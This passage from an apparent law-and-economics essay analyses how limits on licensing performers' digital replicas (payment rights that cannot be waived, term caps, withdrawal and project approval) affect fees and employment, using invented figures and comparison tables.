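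A right to payment that performers cannot waive helps where control over the use of a replica is least useful. A studio need not ask a blurred extra for approval, but it could owe a fixed sum for every scan it reuses. The right would not help a performer who objects to the role itself, because the studio could still put her in an advertisement she hates as long as it paid her. It also depends on records, because a performer cannot claim a share of revenue from a use she has never heard of. Without a duty to report uses, the right would mainly help performers with lawyers.

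### Whether performers pay for their own protection

The main economic objection to all of these limits is that clients will pass the cost on to performers. A client that gets less from each licence will offer lower fees or hire fewer people, so performers may lose income for a protection they did not choose.

Richard Craswell, an American law professor, showed in a 1991 article that buyers can gain from a legally required warranty even if sellers pass on its full cost. He was answering critics who made the equivalent argument about consumer protection, that buyers gain nothing because sellers raise their prices. Buyers who value the warranty at more than the price increase are better off. When buyers differ, the price adjusts to the ones who are close to not buying, so those who value the warranty most can gain while those who value it least lose.

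The same reasoning applies to fees. Suppose (the figures are invented) that many equally suitable voice actors want a recording job, and each could earn $500 elsewhere. A perpetual licence to clone the voice would cost the actor $400 in future work, and a ten-year licence would cost her $250. The shorter licence therefore saves her $150, but it is worth $100 less to the client. Suppose the law then limits licences to ten years.

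| Situation | Fee before | Fee after | Actor's gain | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors understand the clause and fees can move | $900 | $750 | $0 | $50 |
| Actors overlook the clause and fees can move | $500 | $500 | $150 | −$100 |
| A minimum fixes the fee at $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $150 | −$100 |

Actors who understand the clause demand $900 for a perpetual licence but accept $150 less for a ten-year one, so the limit lowers their fee by exactly what it is worth to them. The client would offer the ten-year licence even without a law, because the shorter term costs it $100 and saves it $150 on the fee. A law changes the contract only if the limit is worth less to the actor than it costs the client. If the limit were worth $60 to the actor, the fee would fall by $60, the client would lose $40, and any job on which the client stood to gain less than $40 would disappear.

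Actors who overlook the clause accept $500 for a licence that costs them $400, leaving them with $100. The client cannot cut the fee when the law shortens the licence, because actors who never noticed the clause will not accept less money for a better one. The pass-on objection is therefore weakest where performers have not understood what they signed, as was true of Marston and probably of many people who click to accept a client's standard terms.

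A minimum fee also stops the client from passing on the cost by lowering pay, but the client may then hire fewer people. In the earlier example, an actor at a scale of $1,200 accepted a rider that cost her $800 and was worth $300 to the producer. If the law bans the rider, an actor who still gets the job gains $800. An actor who loses the job is $200 worse off, because the job with the rider left her with $400 and she could earn $200 elsewhere. Performers as a group gain if fewer than 80 per cent of the jobs disappear. The producer would drop only the parts whose value to it exceeds the $1,200 fee by less than $300, which might include some extras but few speaking roles.

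That calculation does not help the extra whose job disappears, and Craswell's point about differences applies here too. A young actor who expects to become famous may value a ten-year limit at thousands of dollars, while the retiring actor values it at nothing and may lose half her fee because of it. A law that binds both moves money from the retiring actor to the young one.

Wages rose after Oregon's noncompete ban, but Johnson and Lipsitz's results suggest that a protection can reduce employment when pay cannot fall. How far either result applies to replicas depends on how much producers value the rights they ask for. If a studio's contracts include "any project" mainly because nobody objects, the studio will give up the phrase without cutting many fees.

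### The limits applied

The table assumes that no union agreement applies and that nobody can waive the limit.

| Limit | Actor given the rider | Star | Background actor | Non-union voice actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assignment, licences allowed | No effect, since the rider is a licence | Keeps her from selling her identity outright | No effect on a voucher that grants a licence | Helps only if the client's terms assign the right |
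| Ten-year maximum | Stops new uses after ten years | Same, probably for a lower fee | Little help, since most reuse may come sooner | Client must renew to keep selling her clone |
| Right to terminate after a set period | Valuable if she becomes known | Valuable, and her lawyer will track the date | Seldom worth the trouble of giving notice | Valuable if the client is still in business |
| Withdrawal at any time | Stops new scenes but not a finished film | Makes investment in her replica risky, so her fee may fall | Stops reuse if she learns of it | Stops her clone but may not reach a general model |
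| Approval of each project or kind of use | Reduces "any project" to one film | She can usually negotiate this already | Strong on paper, but the studio may use an anonymous crowd | Workable by kind of use, not by sentence |
| Pay that cannot be waived | Removes "full payment" | Helps if an early deal proves far too cheap | The most useful limit, if the studio must report reuse | Gives her income from each customer's use, if the client keeps records |
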